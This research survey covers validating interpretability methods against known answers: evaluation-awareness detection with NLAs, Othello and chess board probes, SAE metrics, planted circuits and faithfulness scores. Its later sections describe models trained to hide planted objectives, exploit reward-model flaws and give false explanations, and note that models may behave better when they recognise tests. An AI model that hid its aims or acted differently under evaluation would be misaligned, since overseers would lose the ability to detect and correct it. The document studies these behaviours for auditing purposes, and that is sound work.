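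Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, partly to find out whether the model recognised safety tests without saying so. A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than usual. Nobody has a separate label for this unstated recognition, because a transcript shows only whether the model wrote that it suspected a test.

The team took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses, generated a description for each token, and had an automated grader check the descriptions for signs that the model thought it was being evaluated. A transcript counted as aware if at least one description showed such signs. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding, 26% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% in ordinary use of Claude.

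The rule makes these percentages hard to interpret. If each description independently had a probability p of being flagged, the share of transcripts counted as aware would be

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

This equals 26% when p is only about 0.006, or six descriptions in a thousand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is arbitrary and recommend using the results only to compare conditions. Two of them graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%. This agreement shows that the grader applied their definition consistently, but it doesn't show that a flagged description reflects a belief.

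Instead of using a label, they made three predictions. Measured awareness should be higher in tests than in real use, should rise when they steered the model towards awareness and fall when they steered it away, and should fall when they made test prompts more realistic. The results generally matched, even where the model almost never mentioned being tested. Since any of these predictions could have failed, the matches indicate that the measure isn't just noise. Measured awareness was also low in real conversations flagged as harmful, which are a harder comparison because they can resemble safety tests.

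Šekrst and Geld object that these experiments don't separate a belief about being tested from a representation of artificial prompts or benchmark formatting, which would change in the same way. The grader's examples lend this objection some support, because the grader counted a description as aware if it noted that the text was consistent with the format of SWE-bench. The verbalizer is a copy of Opus 4.6 and may recognize that format itself, so it could have added the benchmark's name when the activation represented only a certain kind of programming task. The steering test doesn't resolve the objection either, because the team built the steering vectors from a prompt stating that the model was being tested. An accurate verbalizer should therefore mention testing once those vectors are added, whatever the model believed beforehand.

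On the blackmail test, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, which provides at least a partial label for awareness. The NLA's descriptions showed less awareness than the model had openly expressed. The researchers attribute this mainly to sampling only 50 tokens from very long responses, but they also found that descriptions of tokens right next to the model's statement didn't mention it. The NLA can miss awareness that is plain from the text, so a low reading is weak evidence that a model is unaware.

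In a separate experiment, an automated auditor investigated a model in which researchers had planted a hidden motive, so the correct answer was known. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the auditor found the motive in 12–15% of runs with an NLA and under 3% with other tools. The team had extended an earlier grading rubric to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, which may favour NLAs, but it finalised the rubric before grading all the runs.

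Anthropic's researchers advise using other methods to confirm what an NLA suggests. Šekrst and Geld reply that this works for ordinary behaviour but is hardest to do for hidden beliefs and aims, where people most want to use the tool. Denamganaï found one claim about a model's processing that can be checked, which is whether a hint in the prompt caused the model's choice on a multiple-choice question. Rerunning the model without the hint provides the label. For both Qwen and Gemma, a linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint. These models are much smaller than Opus 4.6, so the result may not carry over, but Anthropic could run the same test on its own models.

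## Board-game models, where the rules supply the labels

Like Denamganaï's hint test, board games provide labels that don't depend on anyone's opinion, and they do so for millions of positions. A model trained only on lists of moves never receives the board as input, but the rules determine what is on every square after every move, and a short program can compute it. Researchers can therefore test whether a probe finds the board in the model's activations without judging any example themselves.

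### Othello-GPT

In Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a sequence of square names, such as C5, and the model learned to predict the next one. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, since a model trained without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves, had an error rate of only 0.02%.

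The team then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes reached at most 79.6% accuracy, compared with 73.3% when trained on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes, small networks with one hidden layer, reached 98.3%, compared with 74.6% on random weights. Li and colleagues concluded that the model's representation of the board "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

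They also tested whether the model uses this representation. They adjusted its activations until the nonlinear probe's output showed a different disc on one square, then compared the model's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The model averaged 0.12 errors per case, counting both illegal moves it included and legal ones it missed, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. These are the best accuracies at any layer in the two studies:

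| Probe | Labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 79.6% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | not tested | 99.6% |

The new directions also worked for steering. Adding a "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations changed a disc's owner with 0.10 errors per case, compared with 2.72 without steering. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc with 0.02 errors per case, compared with 2.73.

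### One square through two moves

The square D5 shows why the relabelling matters. A game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4, where the letter gives the row. Black plays C5, which traps the white disc on D5 between C5 and E5. White answers with C4, which traps the disc on D4 but does not change D5.

| Position | To move | Colour of D5 | Relative label of D5 |
|---|---|---|---|
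| Start | Black | white | yours |
| After Black plays C5 | White | black | yours |
| After White plays C4 | Black | black | mine |

Black's move changes the colour of D5 but not its relative label, and White's move does the reverse. Now suppose that the activations store two numbers along separate directions: r, which is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and t, which is +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The colour, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is their product:

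c = r × t

A linear probe can only compute w₁r + w₂t + b, which has to be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. Black discs occur when r and t are both +1 or both −1. The probe's outputs for those two cases sum to 2b, so b must be positive. White discs occur when r and t have opposite signs, and the outputs for those two cases also sum to 2b, so b must be negative. No linear probe can satisfy both conditions. A nonlinear probe can in effect multiply r by t, so it recovers the colour from a representation that is linear in "mine" and "yours".

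Both sets of labels come from the same rules and are equally true of the board. The rules determine which disc is on D5, but the researchers chose whether to call it "black" or "yours". That choice led them to a wrong conclusion about the form of the representation, although their finding that the model tracks the board and uses this information has held up.

The unsuitable vocabulary lowered the linear probe's score, so the test wasn't circular. But a low score can't show whether the labels or the assumption of linearity is wrong. Li and colleagues switched to a nonlinear probe, and its success made it look as if the assumption of linearity was wrong. If they had used only nonlinear probes, they would have had no sign of a problem. Nanda and colleagues call the danger "projecting our preconceptions". They also found that some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and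 others only to the opponent's, which supports the new vocabulary without relying on probes.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested whether a linear score of 75% is partial evidence that the model tracks colours. The test used a baseline that is given who placed each disc but never changes the disc's colour afterwards. The baseline was right about 80% of the time and Garg's own linear colour probe 74%, so the probe's score is no evidence that the model keeps track of trapped discs. For "mine" and "yours", the baseline scored 81% and the linear probe 99%, which closes 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

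Even the better vocabulary is incomplete, because it covers only the current contents of each square. Nanda and colleagues found that the model also represents which discs have just changed colour. Late in the game, they could often read the legal moves correctly from an earlier layer than they could the whole board, so the model may be using shortcuts that don't need the full board.

### Scoring sparse autoencoders on chess and Othello

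Unlike probes, SAEs are trained without labels for the properties they might find. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 SAEs on Othello-GPT and more than 500 on a similar chess model. To check what the SAEs had found, they compared the features with a list of yes-or-no properties that a program can compute from the board. The basic list has one property for each kind of piece on each square, for a total of 768 in chess and 128 in Othello. For chess, they added strategic properties, such as whether a piece is pinned.

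Their coverage score finds the feature that best detects each property and averages the results. If G is the list of properties, then

coverage = (1/|G|) × Σ (highest F1 score of any feature for property g)

where the sum runs over every g in G. A second score, board reconstruction, uses features that are right at least 95% of the time when they signal a property. It combines them to rebuild the board in games not used to choose them, and measures the result with F1. The best scores on the basic lists were:

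| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

These scores clearly separate trained networks from random ones, which the automated label scores for language models often did not. They also showed an advantage of larger SAEs that did not appear in the usual measures of reconstruction and sparsity.

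The coverage of about 0.5 is harder to interpret. The linear probes show that the information is in the activations, so the SAEs may have failed to isolate it. But a feature that responds to a common arrangement of several pieces detects any one of those pieces only some of the time, so it gets a low coverage score even if the model uses the arrangement as a unit. In Othello, a feature for discs that have just changed colour would also score low, because that property isn't on the list.

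Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the properties from their own knowledge of the games and may have missed important ones. They also avoided the problem of relative labels by using only activations from just before White's move. At that point "White" and "mine" apply to the same pieces, so the score can't show which label the features represent.

Later researchers have had mixed success with these metrics. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that they showed little difference between SAE designs, and focused on a language model instead. *Playing Dumb* (2026), a study of a chess model that imitates players of different strengths, used 93 labelled chess concepts to choose which version of each SAE to keep. Its main experiments used a separate set of concepts, which avoids double dipping.

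### Follow-ups from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have strengthened the evidence that models represent the board. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained models on variants of Othello with different rules, including one in which trapped discs disappear. The same moves can then produce different boards, so the labels depend on the rules as well as the moves. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" worked in every variant. In models trained on two games at once, directions from one game steered the model in the other game almost as well as that game's own directions did.

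However, two different vocabularies can now achieve the same score. The usual linear probes use 192 separate directions, one for each of three states on 64 squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that learns one vector for each square and one for each state, and combines them:

score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f꜀

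Here rₛ is the vector for square s, f꜀ is the vector for state c, and B is a table of numbers computed from the activations. This probe also reached 99% accuracy, with 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304, and interventions based on either probe left almost no errors. The team could derive the 192 directions from the new probe, and suggests that these directions are projections of a more structured representation. We can't choose between the two descriptions based on accuracy or interventions, so the case for the new one depends on its having fewer parameters and on how well its square vectors reflect the layout of the board.

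Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, devised a test that doesn't depend on how anyone describes the board. They assigned 0 or 1 to each board at random, trained a model further on a few examples, and looked at its predictions for new move sequences. They measured

R = P(same prediction | same board)

D = 1 − P(same prediction | different boards)

A model that learns new tasks in terms of the board should score high on both R and D. A transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.703 on R and 0.624 on D, while an untrained one scored 0.708 and 0.843. The trained models tended to treat different boards alike if those boards allowed the same next moves. When the team trained one to output the board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the same legal moves as the real one.

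This result is compatible with 99% probe accuracy. The probe shows that the board can be read from the activations, and steering shows that the encoded board affects the next move. Neither shows that the model will rely on the encoded board when it learns something else.

The training games matter too. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tested whether a model treats two move sequences alike when they lead to the same board. According to Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games passed this test, but the version trained on championship games did not. Yet Li and colleagues had used nonlinear probes to read the board from their championship-trained model with up to 90.6% accuracy.

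Cao and colleagues extended the labels from squares to moves. The rules determine which moves are illegal, and the team sorted these into three groups: moves onto occupied squares, moves that trap nothing, and moves that would be legal only for the other player. Linear probes could distinguish the groups. The grouping is again a human choice, and the team says the third group is a special case of the second.

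In chess, the evidence that models use the board is weaker. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) tried to provoke illegal moves from chess models by playing against them. One opponent always chose the legal move that most increased the error of a linear board probe. If the model relied on the board that the probe reads, this strategy should have caused many illegal moves. Against a model trained on 10 million random games, it provoked an illegal move in 54% of games, while an opponent playing random moves did so in 67%. Balogh and Jelasity concluded that the boards their probes extract play no causal role in most of the models.

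Their probes used absolute colours, which had failed in Othello, so they may have missed the representation the models use to choose moves. The pair also trained some models jointly with the probe, which encourages a model to make those colours readable. On the same data, the probe-based opponent still did worse than random moves (53% against 70%). This doesn't settle the question either, since a model could store the board in one form for the probe and use another to choose moves. Repeating the attack with "mine" and "yours" would be a direct test.

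### Beyond exact rules

The method works wherever a program or an independent record can supply the correct answer for each input, as in physics. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. They fitted equations to its force predictions for five samples of solar systems and got five different laws, none of them Newton's. They could tell these laws were wrong without relying on their own judgement, because they had used Newton's law to simulate the orbits.

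Geography also provides independent labels, but Garg's results show that such labels don't guarantee that a probe's score is meaningful. Earlier researchers trained probes to predict places' coordinates from the activations of Meta's Llama 2. For places around the world, the spelling of the name alone explained 61% of the variance in location, and the probes explained 88–91%. For places in New York City, spelling explained 33%, while the probes explained 22% for the smaller model and 36% for the larger one. The city results therefore don't show whether the models represent a map or only clues such as borough names.

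Most concepts that safety researchers care about have no rules that supply the correct labels. Garg also examined probes for a user's age, gender, education and social class, which other researchers had trained on role-played conversations written to reveal those attributes. A classifier that saw only the text was right 92–98% of the time and the probes 94–98%, so these scores don't establish whether the model represents the user. For deception or desperation, nobody can write a program that computes the right label from a transcript. Karvonen and colleagues say that developing comparable metrics for natural language "remains a significant challenge". A method's failure on board games is therefore more informative than its success, as with the artificial data for SAEs.

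## Transformers built to contain a known circuit

The rules of Othello determine what is on each square, but not which parts of a network should track it. To test a claim about a circuit, researchers need a network whose workings they already know. Neuroscientists have the same problem with brains. Jonas and Kording (2017) avoided it in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by applying their field's standard tools to a computer chip, whose workings were already known.

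### A chip that runs Donkey Kong

The chip was the MOS 6502, used in the Apple I and other early home computers. Engineers understand it at every level, from its 3,510 transistors to the instructions it carries out. Jonas and Kording used a simulation that let them record or remove any transistor while the chip started up one of three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

They removed transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game. These transistors perform simple functions, such as parts of an addition, but a researcher could mistakenly label one a "Donkey Kong transistor" because removing it stopped only that game. The result would probably not carry over to other games.

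Other tools did little better. The activity of five transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the latest pixel, though none was directly related to it. A method for inferring which regions influence each other found, correctly, that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. In Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. A summary of all the activity correctly picked out the chip's clock signal, but that doesn't explain how a processor carries out an instruction.

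The removal experiment correctly showed that the game needs the transistor, since the game stopped without it. It would be a mistake to conclude that the transistor's function is to run that game. Jonas and Kording could recognise this as a mistake only because they knew what the transistors do.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

With transformers, researchers can write the mechanism themselves. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, described a compiler that translates a readable program directly into a transformer's weights, without any training. One of their programs calculates, at each position in a text, what fraction of the letters so far are "x":

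1. Mark each letter 1 if it is "x" and 0 if it isn't. Call this list is_x.
2. For each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
3. Average is_x over the selected positions.

For the input "x a c x", is_x is 1, 0, 0, 1 and the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The first step looks at one letter at a time, so Tracr builds it into an MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. The other two steps combine information from several positions, so Tracr builds them into an attention head. Of the 14 activation dimensions, one holds is_x, one holds the output and 12 hold the input.

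Compiled networks are much tidier than real ones. To make them more realistic, Lindner and colleagues trained a compression step to fit the activations into fewer dimensions, leaving the other weights unchanged. The fraction program worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A program for sorting numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its activations had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the original ones. The compiled version had used a separate dimension for each possible target position of a number, whereas the compressed version apparently stored the position as a single quantity. After even this limited training, the original program was no longer an exact answer key to how the network worked.

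### Training a network to follow a program

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to produce transformers with both realistic weights and known circuits. They trained 86 small transformers from scratch and made a test of the circuit part of the training. Of the circuits, 85 came from compiled programs and one is a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

Before training, the researchers assign each step of the program to a component of the new network. For the fraction program, they assign the computation of is_x to an MLP and the averaging to a randomly chosen attention head in the next layer. The network has more heads than the program needs, so some are left unassigned.

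Training then uses pairs of inputs, a base and a source. Take "x a c x" as the base and "a a a x" as the source:

1. Run the program on the base, but replace is_x with its values from the source, which are 0, 0, 0, 1. The program now outputs 0, 0, 0, 1/4. Run the network on the base too, replacing the assigned MLP's activations with those from the source, and adjust the weights to bring its output closer to 0, 0, 0, 1/4.
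2. Run the network on the base again, but take the activations of a component with no job from the source. The output should still be 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, so training penalises any departure from it.
3. Run the network on the base without any swap, and train it to give the correct output.

Write P(b) and N(b) for the outputs of the program and the network on base b, and add V ← s when V takes its value from source s. If component V has the job of computing variable v, and component U has no job, the three steps train the network towards

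N(b; V ← s) = P(b; v ← s)

N(b; U ← s) = P(b)

N(b) = P(b)

An earlier method used only the first and third conditions. To show why that isn't enough, Gupta and colleagues consider a program that computes 3x + 2 and a network with three components, only one of which is meant to affect the output. Suppose the components hold 3x + 2, x and −x, and the network adds them up. For x = 1 it correctly outputs 5. If the first component takes its value from x = 4, the output is 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, which matches the program's output for x = 4. But if the second component takes its value from x = 4, the output changes from 5 to 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, and only the second condition rules out a network that behaves this way.

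### Checking the planted circuit

Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main models until they passed both kinds of swap on all the validation data. They then measured how often swapping a single component changed the output. For components outside the circuit, the rate was usually zero and never above 9%. In 11 of the 16 models, swapping any component inside the circuit changed the output practically every time. When the team ran the same test on GPT-2 small, some components outside the published IOI circuit had larger effects than some inside it.

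A network trained to pass swaps will probably pass them, so the team also tried replacements they hadn't used in training. Replacing a component's activations with their average gave much the same results. When they used zeros, components outside the circuit often affected the output. In one task, the median such component changed the output 75% of the time.

The training conditions allow this. A component that adds 2 to the output on every input passes the second condition because its value is the same for the base and the source, but setting it to zero lowers the output by 2. Gupta and colleagues accept that their circuits may therefore not be entirely true, but they note that many researchers consider zero replacement unreliable.

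Replacing everything outside the circuit at once disrupted the models more. With averages as replacements, accuracy on the classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%, and on the fraction task no output came within 0.05 of the original. For 69 models added later, the team replaced a random half of the components outside the circuit at the same time during training, so that these components couldn't learn to substitute for one another. The planted circuit is a known answer only for the kind of replacement used in training.

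### Comparing methods on planted and learned circuits

Gupta and colleagues used the 16 models to compare methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, did clearly better than subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the components. In an earlier comparison on published circuits, the two had done about equally well. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of every connection at once from the network's gradients, did badly. EAP-IG, a refinement that averages gradients over several steps, was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

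The inventors of the methods could not influence which connections counted as correct, which is an improvement on using published circuits. But the way the team planted the circuits may have affected how the methods ranked. The trained models had very small gradients, possibly because the team had trained them until they performed perfectly, and this could explain why some gradient-based methods did poorly. ACDC instead looks for circuits by replacing activations, which is also how the training defined them.

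*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark that combines one planted circuit with several ordinary language models. Developers submit results for scoring on a private test set, so they can't tune a method to the answers. The four tasks are IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. One track compares methods for finding circuits, and the other compares methods for finding a single variable, such as the carried digit in an addition.

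Nobody knows the true circuit in the ordinary models, so the first track relies on faithfulness there:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the difference between the scores of two competing answers, N is the whole network, C is the circuit with everything else replaced, and ∅ is the network with everything replaced. If f = 1, the circuit separates the two answers as well as the whole network does. The benchmark averages the distance between f and 1 over circuits of many sizes. For the planted IOI circuit, it instead measures how well a method ranks the known connections above the others, using AUROC. These are some of the results for IOI:

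| Method | Planted circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, distance from 1 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, activations version | 0.81 | 0.03 |

Exact patching scores best on GPT-2 but worse than random on the planted circuit. This is odd because EAP is only a quick approximation to exact patching. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching may have done badly because they ran it on fewer examples, since it is slow. It also tests connections one at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many together. Because the columns differ in both model and measure, the table can't show whether the planted model is unusual or the faithfulness measure gives scores that are too high.

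### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested the faithfulness score itself, using pairs of circuits of equal size. They took ten tasks from InterpBench and four tasks with published circuits in pretrained models: IOI, comparing years, completing acronyms and completing Python documentation. To run a circuit S, they replaced the signals on all connections outside it with values from another prompt (resampling), averages or zeros. For replacement method a, their main measure of faithfulness is

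F(S, a) = −average of D(p_M ‖ p_S,a)

where p_M and p_S,a are the probabilities that the intact model and the circuit give to possible answers. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical, so higher values of F are better.

The team then measured held-out agreement, Q(S), on 100 new prompts. This is the share of answers on which the circuit's first choice matches the intact model's, except in the task on years, where any valid later year counts. For two circuits B and W, the faithfulness score misranks the pair if

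Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W, a) > F(B, a)

The circuits came from four discovery methods: ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and a version of subnetwork probing that works on connections. With resampling, faithfulness misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs in the pretrained models, depending on the method.

Most of these errors were small. The average loss in agreement was between 0.87 and 1.96 percentage points, and the team set no minimum gap, so near-ties count as misrankings. The two measures can also disagree for a harmless reason. Suppose the intact model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.51 and "John" 0.49. Circuit W gives them 0.49 and 0.51, and circuit B gives them 0.95 and 0.05. D is about 0.0008 for W and 0.80 for B, so W is far more faithful, but only B agrees with the model's first choice. It is hard to say that B describes the model better on this prompt.

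Geng and colleagues measure held-out agreement while resampling signals outside the circuit, so the result depends on an intervention they chose. They acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without containing the actual mechanism. To support Q, they cite the planted circuits' scores of between 97.33% and 100%. But the builders of InterpBench had trained those models to keep their answers when outside components took values from other inputs, so high scores were to be expected. The published circuit for Python documentation scored only 34%.

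The planted circuits are still useful here because researchers have a reason other than Q to consider them correct. Geng and colleagues made rival circuits for each one by swapping some of its connections for others. With resampling, faithfulness misranked at most 9.3% of the pairs that included the planted circuit on any InterpBench task, and the average loss never exceeded 0.34 points.

With zeros, the score could fail badly, as it did on InterpBench task 93, which swaps neighbouring items in a list. Faithfulness misranked 129 of the 180 pairs of planted circuit and rival, and the circuit it ranked higher was worse by 61.29 points on average. All 30 rivals that had lost three quarters of the planted connections scored higher than the planted circuit, though they agreed with the model on 10.78% of answers on average, compared with 99.89% for the planted circuit.

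With averages instead of zeros, the score misranked none of these 180 pairs. The failure is therefore strong evidence against zero replacement on this task, but not against faithfulness scores in general. A likely cause is that InterpBench's training allows constant contributions, which zeros would remove. The Task 93 model isn't among the 16 that Gupta and colleagues checked for these contributions, but its training allowed them too.

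Geng and colleagues offer a broader explanation. Replacing the outside signals changes the inputs to the remaining components, and one circuit may perform better than another under the new conditions. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs of discovered and planted or published circuits, with a gap of at least 0.5 points. For each pair, they restored some of the intact model's signals, trying up to 50 random selections. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection reversed the ranking on both the original prompts and new ones. They had sorted the outside connections into groups, and in 60 pairs restoring about 5% of these groups was enough to reverse the ranking.

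The small restorations are more convincing because restoring most of the signals may supply information that the circuit can't compute, as the team acknowledges. The 96% is also not an estimate for misranked pairs in general, because the search needed only one success in many attempts.

The kind of replacement best explains the disagreement between faithfulness and held-out agreement when faithfulness was measured with averages or zeros. But half of the selected cases used resampling for both measures, and the two still disagreed on the same prompts. Part of the disagreement in those cases must come from comparing probabilities in one measure and top predictions in the other.

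### Are planted circuits too clean?

The main objection to all these tests is that planted circuits are simpler and cleaner than learned ones. InterpBench models are tiny and each performs a single task, whereas a language model performs many tasks with the same weights. A method could do well on planted circuits because they are so simple, then fail on a real model. Lindner and colleagues accept this objection and describe tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

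The reply, as with the artificial SAE data and the board games, is that a method's failure on an easy case is still informative. Gupta and colleagues make this argument for their models. Jonas and Kording made it for the chip they studied, which has one type of transistor, no randomness and no part that an experimenter can't reach. They agreed that a brain is not a processor, but saw little reason to expect their methods to work better on the brain.

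This reply is persuasive only if the planted case is easier in the ways that affect the method's performance. InterpBench models are smaller and perform fewer tasks than ordinary networks, but their small gradients may make them harder for EAP. Their dependence on constants may also make them unusually sensitive to zeros. Lindner and colleagues warn that some methods might rely on properties that real models have and compiled ones lack. Researchers therefore need to find the cause of a failure and check whether ordinary models share it before they count the failure against the method.

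The misranking results pass part of that check. With resampling, faithfulness misranked 18.0% of pairs of circuits from the discovery methods in the pretrained models, compared with 8.7% in InterpBench. With zeros, it misranked 41.2% and 28.9%. The tasks and circuits differ, and both comparisons rely on Q, but misranking is not confined to planted circuits.

Gupta and colleagues suggest training each network to implement many circuits at once, which would make it more like a language model while keeping the correct circuits known. Other researchers plant a decision rule or a behaviour in an ordinary language model, which is more realistic but leaves more of the mechanism unknown.

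## Hidden rules and behaviours planted by one team and sought by another

A planted behaviour can serve as the answer in a blind test. One team trains the behaviour into a language model and keeps it secret. A second team investigates the model and submits an explanation, which someone then compares with the planted behaviour. The investigators can't fit their labels to the result, because the first team chose the behaviour beforehand and the investigators don't know what it is. Researchers call a model built for this purpose a model organism, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice biologists study. In many of these tests, the first team also trains the model not to admit the behaviour when asked.

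Blind tests let researchers compare different kinds of access to a model. A black-box method uses only the model's inputs and outputs, while a white-box method also uses its activations or weights. If investigators do just as well by only talking to the model, success with a white-box tool is not evidence that the tool helped.

### Anthropic's auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game of this kind with human investigators. The secret concerned reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during training so that it learns to write replies that score well. Anthropic invented 52 flaws that reward models might have, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. It used generated documents to teach Claude 3.5 Haiku that these flaws were real, then trained the model to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited flaws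 outside those 47. The 52 behaviours had only the reward models' supposed preferences in common, so Anthropic concluded that the model had a general objective of pleasing reward models.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the builders had trained it. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, while the fourth could only send it messages and read the replies. After an open-ended investigation, each team learned of one odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. The builders graded the answers. A correct answer had to attribute the behaviour to errors in reward models and identify the 52 flaws.

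The three teams with the training data succeeded, and the fourth failed. All three had found the small part of the data that described the flaws. On the fastest team, one researcher found it in 90 minutes with an SAE. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and searched the active features until one led to the documents about reward models.

It looked as though the SAE had extracted knowledge that the model was concealing. Anthropic then used the same sentence as the query for a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to the query and doesn't use the audited model. The search found the documents just as well, because the sentence and the documents both concern unintended behaviour in AI systems.

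Anthropic found a case where semantic search and the SAE give different results. If the query is an omelette recipe to which the model has added chocolate, semantic search returns more recipes. But some of the SAE features active while the model writes the recipe are about flaws in reward models, and switching those features on and off changed whether the model added the chocolate. This is better evidence for the SAE, although Anthropic's researchers already knew what they were looking for.

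The game can't show how much the white-box tools contributed to the teams' success. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, and Anthropic considers the data crucial. The grading also favoured teams with the data, because its documents contained the full list of flaws. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and notes that a real model's training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains the model's flaws. It also says its work doesn't yet establish whether interpretability helps with audits in practice.

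### Pando's random decision trees

A game with human teams yields one result and can't be repeated once the teams know the answer. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) instead used language models as investigators and trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, each with its own secret rule. Each copy reads a description with ten named fields, five with two possible values and five with numbers, and answers yes or no. In one of the three scenarios, the fields describe an AI system's operating conditions, such as the level of oversight and the risk of a request.

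Each rule is a randomly drawn decision tree that uses between one and four of the fields. A tree with two fields could look like this:

- Is oversight low?
  - If so, is the risk score above 55?
    - Above 55: answer "yes"
    - 55 or below: answer "no"
  - If not, is the risk score above 45?
    - Above 45: answer "no"
    - 45 or below: answer "yes"

The other eight fields make no difference. The rule doesn't have to be sensible. A program draws it at random, so no researcher can choose one that suits a favourite method.

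The team also trained a third of the models to explain their answers truthfully and a third to explain them falsely, and did not train the rest on explanations. In the paper's example, a model answers "yes" because oversight is low, logging is off and the risk score is above 70. A model trained on truthful explanations gives those three reasons. A model trained on false ones cites an unauthorised user, a complex request and a low trust score, none of which affects its answer.

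The investigator, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, receives ten random inputs with the model's answers and may also get one tool's output for the same inputs. It writes a rule, and a second language model uses the rule to predict the answers to 90 other inputs. The score is the share of predictions that match the answers from the model with the planted rule, so nobody has to judge the wording of an explanation.

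Deeper trees are harder to work out from ten examples. If the rule uses a single field, the chance that a wrong two-valued field fits all ten answers, either directly or in reverse, is about 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 0.2%, so ten examples are nearly enough to identify the rule. A tree that uses four fields has 16 endpoints, and ten examples can't reach them all. Investigators with only the examples were right 94.4% of the time on the shallowest trees and 57.2% on the deepest.

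### A bound on what internals can add

Zhong and colleagues proved a limit on how much a white-box tool can help someone who has already questioned the model. Let D be the ten examples, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. Let A(D, V) be the highest accuracy that any method of predicting Y could achieve from D, V and X, and let A(D, V, W) be the highest accuracy when it can also use W. Then

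0 ≤ A(D, V, W) − A(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The term I is the conditional mutual information. It measures how much W reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows D, V and X.

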